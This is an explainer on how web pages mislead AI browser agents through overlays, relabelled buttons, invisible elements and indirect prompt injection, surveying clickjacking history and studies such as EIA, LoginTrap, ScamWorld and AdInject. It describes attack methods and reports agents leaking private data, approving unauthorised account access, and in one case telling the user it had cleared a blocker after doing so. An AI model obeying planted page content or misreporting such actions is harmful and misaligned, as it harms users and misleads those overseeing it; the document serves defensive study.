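# How web pages mislead AI browser agents through overlays and altered labels

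## What is a browser agent, and why can a web page mislead it?

A browser agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating in a browser. The user describes a task, such as comparing three sofas by price and delivery time, in ordinary language, and the agent works through the sites without further direction. Older browser automation followed a script that a programmer wrote for one site. A browser agent instead works out each step from what the current page shows. This lets it handle sites that nobody prepared it for, but also makes it depend on what those sites display.

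Because of that dependence, anyone who controls part of a page can try to mislead the agent. They can cover the content with a pop-up, mislabel a button, or write text meant for the model rather than for human readers. An agent that acts on any of this may hand over personal details or send a message that its user never asked for. Critics use the term "dark patterns" for similar tricks that some web designers have long played on people.

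### Products at the end of 2026

Google's Chrome browser has a built-in agent called auto browse. In early December 2026, Google extended it from its two most expensive AI subscriptions to the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). One Google vice-president had recently used it to complete a school-lottery form of more than ten pages. Kanchwala reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that Google warns web pages can contain instructions meant to manipulate such agents.

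Atlas, OpenAI's best-known browser agent, no longer exists as a separate product. It gets no more updates (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), and an earlier notice told users to save their bookmarks before 9 August 2026 (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). In its place, ChatGPT has a browser inside its desktop app and an extension that works in the user's regular Chrome, including on sites where the user is already signed in (OpenAI, *Using your computer and browser*). According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, the extension has been able to operate open tabs in its "Work" mode since 15 October 2026, while its "Chat" mode only reads them.

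Anthropic offers all its paying subscribers a browser extension, Claude in Chrome, which its guide *Get started with Claude in Chrome* calls "still risky" even with safety classifiers. Once an administrator has switched the feature on, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork opens a hidden tab in the Edge browser and works there with the user's own sign-ins (Nopanen, *Copilot Cowork browser use*, 2026). By mid-November it was generally available to Microsoft 365 Copilot licence holders, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入*, 2026). In September, Perplexity began requiring usage credits for browser control in its Comet browser, and paying subscribers complained (Cubbins, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser*, 2026).

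Where an agent runs matters for security because a misled agent can do only what its browser can do. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements. An extension in the user's own browser can use the open tabs and signed-in accounts. An agent that launches a fresh browser on the user's machine starts without those accounts but can still reach local files. An agent in a remote, isolated browser starts without access to either. Some products don't fit neatly into one category. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, runs remotely but keeps cookies that let it return to a signed-in site, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains.

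### Observe, choose, act

These agents all run the same loop. Suppose a user asks for the lowest price of a 55-inch television. The agent opens a search engine, and its software sends the model the task and a description of the page. The model returns one action, such as a click on the first shop in the results. The software performs the click, the shop's page loads, and the model receives a description of the new page. Its next actions are to type the screen size into the shop's search box, then sort the results by price, then note the cheapest set and go on to the next shop. The loop ends when the model marks the task complete or the software reaches a stopping condition.

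Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, write the choice at step t as a formula:

a_t = Π(s_t, T, B, H_t)

Here a_t is the next action, and Π is the agent together with its model. T is the task (find the lowest price), and B is background information from the user, such as a name or a delivery address. H_t is the history of all earlier observations and actions, and s_t is the current observation, which the software extracts from the page. An action has up to three parts: an operation such as click or type, an argument such as the text to type, and a target on the page.

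Someone who controls only the page can change s_t but not T, B or Π, and changing s_t may be enough to mislead the agent. If they add a sign-in overlay to the shop's page while the task, background and history stay the same, the model has to determine whether signing in is a step towards the lowest price, as it is on some honest shops. Because H_t contains earlier observations, a false notice also stays among the model's inputs after the agent has left the page that carried it.

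### What the agent receives, and how it clicks

An agent's software can describe a page to the model in several ways.

- A screenshot is an image of the page as a person would see it, with its pictures, layout and overlays. It does not show where a link leads.
- The markup is the page's code. It contains link addresses and sometimes text that never appears on screen. Raw markup is long and noisy, so most software filters it first.
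- The accessibility tree is a structured list of the page's controls, which the browser makes for screen readers. Each entry has a role and a name, for example a button named "Add to basket".
- A numbered list of controls is shorter still. The software keeps the elements that a user can operate and gives each a number; some agents also draw the numbers onto the screenshot.

A screenshot-only agent gets an image of the page, while a screenshot-and-markup agent also gets a list of controls from the code. Each channel leaves out some information. An agent that reads only the page's structure may miss a price shown inside a banner image, and a screenshot-only agent cannot compare a link's wording with its address. Combining channels fills some of these gaps, but Shapira and colleagues point out that it also gives an attacker more places to put misleading content.

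The two kinds of agent also usually click differently. A screenshot-only agent gives pixel coordinates, and the browser delivers the click to whatever is on top at that point, so an overlay can receive a click meant for the page beneath it. A screenshot-and-markup agent gives a control's number, and its software activates the matching control. This avoids errors of aim, but the model still picks the number based on the control's label. The page's author can choose any label, and browsers do not check that a button marked "Close" closes anything. People face the same problem in clickjacking, where a layered page tricks them into clicking something other than what they see.

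Real products combine these methods. The permissions Anthropic lists for Claude in Chrome let it read page text, take screenshots, and check the screen size so that its clicks land in the right place.

A newer method, a proposed web standard called WebMCP, lets a site offer tools directly to AI agents, bypassing the visible page. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a version that discovers a page's tools automatically, with a setting to turn it off. The site supplies these tools as well as the page, so the agent still faces the question of whether to trust the site.

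### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

Prompt injection is text or images from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the model reads during a task, so the attacker needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI model to approve the CV. A visual prompt injection works through the appearance of the rendered page.

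Nearly everything a browser agent reads can contain malicious instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. Even a user who only asks for a summary of unread email exposes the agent to instructions from anyone who knows the user's address.

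The underlying weakness is easiest to understand by comparing it with an older one, SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form field, and a poorly written program runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the user's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction.

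Language models offer no such separation. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. That sequence contains the developer's rules, the request for a television and the text of the shop's page. Developers can mark the page text as untrusted, train the model to give it less authority, or screen it for attacks beforehand. These measures make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it still can.

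David C is a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article on 8 December 2025. The article concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. David C hedges this conclusion, which is based on how current models work and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps the two kinds of input apart. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker with few privileges gets it to use its greater privileges on the attacker's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but the article describes current language models as "inherently confusable". It therefore recommends that designers limit what a model can do once confused, and not use one at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

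Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. Its agreement carries some weight because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the problem being solvable. OpenAI puts much of its effort into finding attacks and retraining the model against them, while David C puts more emphasis on fixed limits outside the model.

People disagree about how much an incomplete defence is worth. Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, rejects the common argument that no security measure is perfect and that one which works 99% of the time is still worth having. He points out that a correctly applied parameterised query works every time, and that databases would be unsafe to use if it worked only 99% of the time. Scale supports his view, because if ten thousand agents visit a hostile page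 and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, about a hundred will. The comparison with scams suggests a more forgiving standard, since people keep using email even though some fall for phishing. Which standard fits depends largely on what the agent can do when it fails.

### Who controls what the agent reads

An attacker does not need to own the site the agent visits. The attacker Shapira and colleagues describe can only post a comment or review on a legitimate site, buy an advertisement through an ad network, or write a forum post, email or shared document. This attacker cannot run code in the browser, take over the user's session, alter the task or observe the model's reasoning. In its normal operation, the agent collects the planted text along with the rest of the page. The model treats the text as guidance and changes its plan, and the agent carries out the new plan with all the access it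 has. According to Shapira and colleagues, the most effective text is written to look like help with the user's request rather than to cancel it.

They also assume that the user hands over the task and stops watching. Current products keep the user involved to different degrees. Claude in Chrome's side panel starts in a mode that approves most actions automatically and pauses for some, while ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before it uses a site.

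Guo and colleagues consider an attacker with more control over the page. This attacker copies a real site, adds a pop-up and runs the login page the pop-up leads to, but still does not know the user's task, which model the agent uses or what safety rules it has.

| Who | Can change | Cannot normally change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site's owner | All text, markup, labels, overlays and link destinations on the site | The user's task, the agent's software, other sites |
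| An advertiser | The advertisement's words and pictures, and the page it leads to | The rest of the host page, if the site confines advertisements to a frame |
| A commenter or reviewer | Words inside the comment, and on some sites a link or picture | The site's own buttons and layout, if the site filters out code |
| The maker of a cloned site | Everything on the copy, including its login form | The real site, its address, and the cookies the browser holds for it |

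The last entry reflects a browser rule that separates sites by origin, meaning the scheme, host and port a page comes from. A copy of a shop's site at another address therefore cannot read the real shop's cookies, but the rule does not stop an agent from typing the user's details into the copy.

The attacks available to someone also depend on how much control they have over the page. Adding a full-page overlay or relabelling a checkout button generally requires the control a site's owner has. An attacker without it has to break into a site or draw the agent to a page of their own, which they can do with a link in a comment or an advertisement.

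### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's objective is met, but they define that objective differently. Guo and colleagues observe that many studies count an attack as successful once the agent performs a target action, such as clicking the planted button. Their own study counts a success only when the agent enters or submits private information on the attacker's page. If, in 100 trials, 80 agents click a false pop-up, 50 reach the login page behind it and 30 submit a password, the success rate is 80%, 50% or 30%, depending on which step counts as success.

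The definition of a trial varies too. If each attack attempt succeeds 10% of the time, a study that counts any success in ten independent attempts will report a rate of about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) for the same agent. Some agents also fail at the task before they reach the hostile content, and a study that leaves out those runs will report a higher rate than one that counts them as failed attacks.

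## How can a button say one thing and do another?

A page's author writes a button's label as text and sets what the button does separately, with a link address or a script. Most sites make the two match only because they want their visitors to succeed.

Attackers used misleading buttons against people long before browser agents existed, and their best-known method was clickjacking. Browser makers eventually found workable defenses against it, but these don't cover the case that matters most for agents.

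### Clickjacking against people

A web page can display another site inside a frame, a rectangle within the page. Publishers use frames for advertisements, and shops use them for payment forms. In June 2002, Jesse Ruderman objected that frames were transparent by default in *iframe content background defaults to transparent*, a report to the makers of the Mozilla browser. A hostile page could show a site such as Yahoo in a frame and add items of its own. If the framed site was Amazon, a click inside the frame would act on the visitor's account and could spend their money.

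A Mozilla developer replied that a hostile page could already place items on top of a frame. Forbidding that would break legitimate sites whose drop-down menus open over framed advertisements. Ruderman suggested that the browser grey out a partly covered frame and ignore clicks on it, but the developers closed the report without making the change.

Six years later, the security researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman rediscovered the problem and coined the word "clickjacking", according to *On the fragility and limitations of current Browser-provided Clickjacking protection schemes* (Lekies, Heiderich and colleagues, 2012). In the basic attack, a hostile page takes a site where the visitor is already signed in, loads it in a transparent frame, and lays that frame over something the visitor wants to click, such as a game. The visitor sees only the game, but the click goes to the signed-in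 site because the topmost layer receives it even when that layer is transparent, according to a wiki page of the standards body W3C.

Hansen and Grossman had planned to present their findings in September 2008, but Adobe told them that one of their demonstrations exploited an unpatched flaw in an Adobe product, Grossman said in CGISecurity's *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (2008). At Adobe's request, they gave only part of the talk on 24 September. In October another researcher, Guy Aharonovsky, published a demonstration that secretly switched on a visitor's webcam and microphone by changing the settings of Adobe's Flash plug-in. Hansen released more details the same day, according to ITBusiness.ca's *How hackers can turn on your Webcam and microphone*. By then Grossman had heard that browser makers had known of the underlying problem since 2002.

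In the December 2009 article *top 10 Web hacking techniques*, Grossman listed buttons for bank transfers, router settings and friend requests among those at risk, but cautioned that a possible attack is not always probable. Clickjacking did become common, mostly in a modest form. In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues describe two widespread kinds of attack, which tricked people into pressing Twitter's "Tweet" button or Facebook's "Like" button and so spread links to the attackers' sites. Lekies and colleagues report that Facebook estimated one company it sued had earned about $1.2 million a month this way.

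Websites first defended themselves with frame-blocking scripts, which check whether a page is inside a frame and, if so, replace the outer page with it. Attackers found ways to disable the scripts, so browser makers moved the check into the browser. *HTTP Header Field X-Frame-Options* (Ross and Gondrom, 2013) describes the resulting instruction, which a site's server sends with a page to tell the browser whether other pages may frame it. The paper reports that many browser makers introduced it in 2009 and 2010. Content-Security-Policy, a broader set of such instructions, has a similar rule that lists the sites that may frame the page, and browsers now give that rule priority over X-Frame-Options.

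Sites were slow to adopt these defenses at first. When Lekies and colleagues surveyed the 20,000 most visited sites, about 15% had any protection, and most of those relied on the weaker scripts. Blocking frames also doesn't suit every site. Facebook's "Like" button is meant to appear inside other people's pages, so Facebook could not forbid framing without giving up the button.

Huang and colleagues proposed a finer check for such cases. A site marks its sensitive controls, and the browser accepts a click on one only if the visitor could see the control and the cursor properly and had time to react. In user studies with 2,064 participants, the researchers' new attacks succeeded 43% to 98% of the time, and the check stopped most of the attacks that depended on clickjacking. Since 2019, Chrome has offered part of this check by letting sites detect whether something is covering a framed control.

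### What the frame rules leave open

All these measures protect one site's controls from another site's page. They still help when an agent does the clicking, because the agent uses an ordinary browser that enforces the same rules. If a bank blocks other sites from loading its pages in frames, a hostile page cannot hide the bank's transfer button under an agent's click or a person's.

When a hostile page draws its own panel and button, however, one author controls the button's label, appearance and destination. The page does not load another site in a frame, so there is no second server that could refuse to let its content be framed. The browser has no rule against the mismatch, since choosing the words on a button is an ordinary part of writing a page.

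The Mozilla developer made a similar point in 2002, telling Ruderman that an attacker can "always just mock up a Yahoo-lookalike page". Huang and colleagues excluded this kind of deception from their defence, classing it as social engineering, which can succeed "even when the system is perfectly designed and built". In their example, a page surrounds an unaltered "Like" button with pictures from a charity. The visitor sees the real button and intends to click it, but is wrong about what they are endorsing.

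People can use other clues, such as the address bar, the address that appears when they hover over a link, or their memory of how a shop normally looks. An agent has only the clues that its software passes to the model, so how easily it can be misled depends on which clues the software leaves out.

### Where a page can contradict itself

A link's label can misstate its destination, and an agent that sees only screenshots cannot check the destination before clicking. An agent that also receives the page's markup may be unable to check it either, because its software often discards the address when shortening the markup into a list. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, shows the same encyclopedia page in three forms. The markup includes each link's address, the accessibility tree gives only the link's role, its name and whether an agent can click it, and the screenshot shows only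 the wording.

Lists made for agents also leave out the address, so the model chooses a link without being given its destination. *SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses lists that give each element's number, type and visible text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes lists of numbers, roles and labels. It also reports that current defences mostly fail against concealed destinations once the attacker adapts to them.

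Passing the button's address to the model would only partly help. The server at that address can redirect the browser to another one, and a button that runs a script may have no address at all. Honest shops also send customers to other companies' sites to pay or sign in, so an unfamiliar address is a reason for caution but not proof of deception by itself.

The rendered page can also differ from its markup. Text that exists only in the markup can mislead an agent that reads markup but not one that sees only the screenshot, and the reverse is true of words inside an image.

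A transparent layer does not change what a screenshot-only agent sees, but it still receives the agent's click, as in clickjacking. Choosing controls by number does not always avoid this. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose software converts the chosen entry back into a region of the rendered page before acting, although the paper's own attack uses a different technique, altering the pixels of an image.

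Timing can produce a similar error. Huang and colleagues note that people need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on screen, and that an attacker can move a control in that interval. A model often takes longer than that to choose an action, so it may click based on an outdated image of the page.

A control's visible text may also differ from its accessibility name. A button that shows only a magnifying glass needs a name such as "Search" for people who use screen readers, so the page's author can supply one that never appears on screen. Agents' software uses these names because they are compact. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field for a parcel's weight that takes up more than 100 lines of markup but only a few lines of the accessibility tree. A false name can mislead an agent that reads the tree, but not one that receives only screenshots.

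An agent that gets both the screenshot and the accessibility tree could compare them, but it would find many harmless mismatches. *AccessGuru* (2025), which describes a system for repairing accessibility faults, lists unclear button labels, ambiguous links and misleading image descriptions among the ordinary violations. Often there is no name to compare. In a collection of mobile-app screens, *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, as did 73% of input controls. These figures are upper limits, since a screen reader can sometimes find a name elsewhere, such as in a hint or a nearby label. The rates for web pages may be better or worse. Even so, an agent that treated every missing or mismatched name as an attack would refuse to use many legitimate interfaces.

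A page can also imitate a notice from the browser or the operating system. In SecureWebArena, the attacker controls everything inside the page but not the browser's address bar or settings, and the pop-ups copy the style of system notifications. If an agent's screenshot covers the whole screen, real notices and imitations appear in the same image, and the model has to distinguish them by position and style. If the screenshot covers only the page, any "browser notice" in it must be an imitation, but the model may not have information about what the screenshot covers.

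An agent that uses both screenshots and markup has a better clue to whether a prompt is real. The browser's own prompts are not part of the page, so they do not appear in a list built from the page's markup. An "Allow" button with a number in that list belongs to the page, whatever it looks like. The model still has to draw that conclusion, and a convincing picture may lead it to the opposite one.

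### An early experiment with invisible elements

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a page's markup contains something that the screenshot does not. The title stands for Environmental Injection Attack because the attacker changes the agent's environment, the web page, and leaves the user's request alone. They presented the study in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

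They attacked SeeAct, a research agent that chose each action in two stages:

description = π₁(i, T, A)

action = π₂(i, h, description, T, A)

In the first stage, the model received a screenshot of the page but not its markup, and described the next step in words, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. In the second, it also received the markup and picked the matching element. An invisible element changes the markup but not the screenshot, so it could mislead only the second stage.

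The researchers used Mind2Web, a public dataset of tasks on real websites, and selected 177 steps that involved personal details. They used saved copies of the pages and invented personal data. They added an invisible element to each page, with text suggesting that the detail belonged there. An attack succeeded if the agent chose that element and typed the correct detail into it.

Against GPT-4V, the strongest of the three models, the attack succeeded in 70% of trials with the most effective of many combinations of design and position, and in 4% with the least effective. Averaged over positions, the designs succeeded between 38% and 45% of the time. The weakest model leaked data far less often, with averages between 5% and 11%, but it also completed only 10% of the steps correctly when there was no attack, compared with 78% for GPT-4V. The attack required the agent to type the right value,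 so a model that could barely fill in a form had little chance of leaking anything.

Liao and colleagues also tried to obtain the user's whole request, such as a travel plan with dates and an email address. Invisible text never worked, because it left the screenshot unchanged. From that screenshot, the agent's first stage kept producing an instruction to enter one detail in one field, and the second stage followed it. When the researchers made the text faintly visible, GPT-4V typed out the whole request in up to 16% of trials, but the other two models never did.

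Little about these attacks would have alerted a user. After leaking a detail, the agent usually carried on with its task. VirusTotal, a malware scanner, flagged none of the altered pages, which contained ordinary sentences rather than the malicious programs it looks for. The new elements left odd gaps in some pages, but the researchers showed that a more careful attacker could remove the gaps.

Liao and colleagues warn that defending against this by removing invisible elements before the model reads the page would break legitimate pages, where menus and other controls often start out invisible and then fade in. Software also cannot discard every instruction in the page text, because labels and help text explain what the form fields are for.

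The 70% figure is less alarming than it looks because the attacker in this study had altered the site's own code, either as a dishonest developer or through a contaminated software library. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can already use conventional methods to steal details that people type into a form. The new danger was theft of the user's whole request, which normally never appears on the page, and the best attack achieved that 16% of the time. The models are also several generations old, and each trial measured a single step, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The two-stage result is more likely to still apply because it follows from what each stage received. Invisible text could change where the agent typed, but text had to be visible to change what it decided to type.

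### Why agents deal with overlays first

An overlay can mislead an agent using only visible elements. It covers the part of the page the agent needs, so the agent usually has to deal with it before going on. If a panel hides a list of prices, a screenshot-only agent can't read or click them. A screenshot-and-markup agent may still have the covered controls in its list of page elements, depending on how its software filters them. But if clicking them has no effect, it also has a reason to turn to the panel.

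Honest sites also use panels that block the rest of the page until the visitor responds, which designers call modal windows. They appear for cookie choices, newsletters, age checks and sign-ins. People have seen so many that they often press "OK" or "Close" without reading. Models probably acquire a similar habit, because an agent may be unable to finish its task until it clears a cookie notice.

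Agents' habit of interacting with overlays is hard to remove because it is usually correct. A rule against touching overlays would protect an agent from false ones but would also stop it on many ordinary sites. The wording of a hostile notice may also look normal, since legitimate sites show session-expiry notices too. Some attacks are cruder. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) misled agents with pop-ups that the researchers expected people to recognise and ignore.

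A smaller overlay can mislead even when the button's label is accurate. Huang and colleagues describe a clickjacking method in which the attacker covers the recipient and amount on a framed payment form but leaves the genuine "Pay" button visible. A visitor who clicks it does make a payment, but is mistaken about whom they are paying and how much. An agent that judged the button only by its label would make the same mistake.

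### The television search, interrupted

Suppose the agent looking for a 55-inch television has searched the shop for that size and sorted the results by price. Before it can note the cheapest set, a panel covers the results with a notice about the session and a button labelled "Continue". The button links to a page on another site, which the attacker runs, instead of renewing the session and bringing back the results as a genuine one would. The notice may have arrived through an advertisement, or the attacker may have altered the shop's page.

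A screenshot-only agent sees the panel and returns the button's position. A screenshot-and-markup agent sees the same picture, along with a list entry containing a number, a role and the name "Continue", and returns the number. The role may be "link" even though the control looks like a button, but many legitimate sites also style links as buttons. With either agent, the browser follows the link.

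| What the agent needs to know | Screenshot | List of controls | Link address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is something covering the results? | Yes, it shows the panel | Often unclear, as covered controls may still be listed | No information |
| What is the control called? | Its visible wording | Its name in the code, which may differ from the visible wording | No information |
| Where does it lead? | No information | Usually no information | The first destination, though the browser may be sent on from there |
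| Did the shop put it there? | Only its style, which anyone can copy | No information | A clue, though honest shops also link to other companies' sites |
| Will it renew the session? | Only the notice's own claim | No information | No, though an address outside the shop is a reason for doubt |

Of these inputs, only the link address distinguishes this notice from an honest one, and many agents don't receive it before they click. Some may receive the new page's address afterwards, which could still stop them from typing anything there, but that would be too late if the link started a download.

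The agent can check whether the session has really expired without using the button, by loading the shop's own address again and seeing whether the results come back. This takes one extra step and doesn't require the model to judge whether the notice is genuine. The check is unreliable if the attacker has altered the shop's page itself, because the same panel may appear again.

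## What does the attacker want the agent to do?

The "Continue" button in the television search leads to a page the attacker runs. The page's content depends on the attacker's goal, and researchers have tested at least seven. The goals differ in how many steps they need after the first click, from none to several, and in how much they depend on accounts the user has left signed in.

When a user signs in, the site gives the browser a session, usually a cookie that the browser sends with every later request. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's.

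### Seven goals and the signed-in session

| Goal | What the attacker gains | What the signed-in session adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entering credentials | A password or personal details to use later from any computer | Little, since a false form works without it, though open accounts give the agent more details to enter |
| Granting a permission | Use of the camera or location, or access to the user's account | For account access, the authority to approve it |
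| Downloading a file | A hostile file on the machine that runs the browser | Little; it matters more whether that machine is the user's own |
| Making a payment | Money | Saved cards, balances and addresses, so the agent need not type a card number |
| Changing a setting | Weaker protection, or a way to take over the account | The access itself, since account settings open only to a signed-in user |
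| Sending a message | A message in the user's name, or private data sent out | The user's identity, contacts and past messages |
| Clicking an advertisement | A visit to the attacker's page | Nothing for the click itself |

If the agent is already logged in, an attacker may not need the password. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page described an unfinished access review as blocking the work and gave a link to the review. The link opened a consent screen for giving a third party's program access to the user's account. The agents clicked the approval button, and one told the user that it had cleared the blocker.

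In a second scenario, the agents registered a webhook, an address to which a service sends notices about account events. The user had asked the agents to finish the setup but had not given an address, so they used the one on the page. Agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs across the two scenarios. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, they completed it in none of 92 runs.

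Hossen describes the agent as a confused deputy that uses the session's authority to approve something the page supplies. The rules against framing that stopped clickjacking don't help, because the agent opens the genuine consent page in the ordinary way. The permission it grants also remains in force after the agent has finished. However, Hossen's test service never asked for a password or a second confirmation at the approval step, and a real service that did so would be harder to exploit.

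Payments also seem easier to obtain than passwords. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 fraudulent websites from reported scams and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Agents went through with between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scams. Across six models, agents proceeded in 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that involved credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

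An earlier study with GPT-4o, *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), found much higher rates but a similar order. It tested five open-source agents on 500 tasks with misleading pop-ups or form fields. The agents granted unneeded permissions in 80.9% of trials, gave away personal details such as an address in 72.0%, and downloaded untrusted files in 69.9%. They gave away sensitive data such as bank card numbers in 56.4%, and this was the goal they most often refused outright. Wu, Hong and colleagues conclude that safety training has concentrated on obvious requests for secrets and neglected actions that look routine. If so, an attacker is more likely to succeed by seeking an approval than a password, and in a signed-in browser the approval may be just as useful.

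Changing a setting can be a first step towards taking over an account. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), WASP is a set of 168 test tasks on GitLab and Reddit. The tasks include making a private profile public and changing the email address used for password resets. Anyone who controls the new address could then reset the password and lock the owner out.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases. In 24.5% of them, the attacker wants only an unauthorised action, such as altering a file or sending a message. In 20.6%, the attacker wants only to extract private data, and in 54.9%, the attacker wants both. A single message can do both kinds of harm, because it goes out in the user's name and can carry private data.

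Downloads are harder to assess because a hostile file usually does nothing until a person or program opens it. The tests generally stop at the download, so they measure exposure to malware rather than infection.

Clicking an advertisement is the least an attacker can want from the agent, and it also brings the attacker the least direct benefit. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that used only the text, pictures and link an advertiser can normally supply. On one set of web tasks, a standard agent with GPT-4o clicked the advertisement in 73% to 94% of trials, depending on whether it received screenshots, the accessibility tree or both. With Claude 3.7, the range was 38% to 67%. The click seldom spoiled the user's task. In one configuration, GPT-4o completed 45.8% of tasks with the advertisement present and 44.9% without it, so a user who looked only at the result would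 have had no reason to suspect an attack.

### How a detour comes to look like part of the task

In most of the attacks described here, the agent chooses the detour itself because of a false claim on the page that the task cannot continue until some other step is complete.

In the television search, the agent planned to search, sort the results and note the cheapest set. After seeing a false sign-in notice, it adds signing in as the first step. The agent is still pursuing the user's goal and can truthfully explain the new step as a way of reaching it. A monitor that checked only whether the agent had abandoned its task would therefore miss the attack.

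Wu, Hong and colleagues compared five kinds of persuasion. Steps presented as part of the existing workflow succeeded in 76.0% of trials and forged authority in 75.8%. The success rate was 69.8% for promised rewards, 65.2% for claims that many other people had complied, and 62.6% for urgency.

The researchers then varied the wording of a harmful extra step at the end of a course registration form. With no added persuasion, the agents carried out the step in 55.0% of trials. The rate rose to 78.4% when the page described the step as necessary to register for the user's course, but fell to 48.4% when the page named a different course. The percentages for individual agents are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests only 12 trials per agent and wording. The 23-point rise is probably real, but the 7-point fall could easily be due to chance.

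Honest sites have prerequisites too, so the agent has to judge both whether the prerequisite is genuine and whether the user's request covers it.

Models that notice the same problem can disagree about whether to continue. In *ScamWorld*, agents mentioned a specific risk before going ahead in 220 of the 492 runs in which they fell for the scam. Those that explained why they continued mostly cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often cited the same request as a reason not to accept the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models recognised 97% of the fraudulent ones. These results suggest that better fraud detection would solve only part of the problem, though the models' stated reasons may not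 be what caused their behaviour.

### Diversion, engagement and compromise

Zhang and colleagues divide an attack into three stages. Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page. Engagement means that it interacts with that page, for example by clicking or typing. Compromise means that it completes the harmful action. As rates, these are:

diversion = D / L

engagement = E / L

compromise = C / N

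N is the total number of runs, and L is the number in which the misleading button leads to an attacker's page. D is the number in which the agent reaches that page, E is the number in which it engages with the page, and C is the number in which it completes the harmful action. Clicking an empty part of the page counts as engagement, but scrolling or going back does not.

The denominators differ because some buttons start a download without opening another page first. Runs with these buttons count only towards compromise, so the compromise rate can exceed the engagement rate, as it did for one undefended agent (89% against 85%).

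A first click is a poor measure of harm because its meaning depends on the attacker's goal. Clicking a button that starts a download completes the attack, but an agent that has only opened a login form can still turn back. Wang and colleagues measured only clicks on the advertisement, arguing that this was the critical step because the attacker controls everything on the next page. But in *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents engaged with 52.4% of pop-up attacks, and only 17.1% achieved the attacker's goal. A click still matters because it exposes the agent to more of the attacker's content. Cao and colleagues therefore report attempted and completed attacks separately.

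Studies also disagree about what completes an attack. For a false login page, Zhang and colleagues count any text typed into the form as a successful attack, even an invented username. Huang, Lu and colleagues count an unauthorised change only if it is still in place when the run ends, so an agent that changes a setting and then restores it has not failed. Their rule suits settings but would not suit passwords, because an agent cannot take back a password it has sent.

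### LoginTrap: from a false prerequisite to a leak

*LoginTrap*, published in August 2026, followed agents from a false prerequisite to the leak of private data. Guo and colleagues copied 80 real web pages and paired them with 1,175 ordinary tasks from the Mind2Web dataset, such as finding or comparing information. The pages covered travel, services, information, shopping and entertainment.

The researchers gave each copy a pop-up that presented signing in as necessary. It had a button leading to a fake login page and another to close the pop-up. The rest of the page was unchanged. The login page had fields for private information and a description suited to the site.

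The attacker does not know the user's task, so the same pop-up has to work on agents doing many different tasks. This makes the attack more practical than one written for a single task.

Each run started in a fresh browser and allowed the agent at most five actions. The researchers recorded an entry when the agent clicked the false login button, and a success only if it then typed private details into the form. They had given the agent these synthetic details as background to its task.

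In the first experiment, Guo and colleagues used one open-source agent, Browser-Use, with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents entered the false login path in 93% of trials and gave up private data in 86%. Since an agent could leak data only after entering, dividing the two gives the conversion from entry to leakage:

86% / 93% ≈ 92%

Out of 100 typical runs, about 7 never took the false path, 7 took it without leaking anything, and 86 leaked data. Counting clicks would have overstated the harm only slightly, unlike in *ANGLER*. A likely reason is that the agents only had to type details they already had into a form, whereas many of the goals in *ANGLER* require several more steps on a working site.

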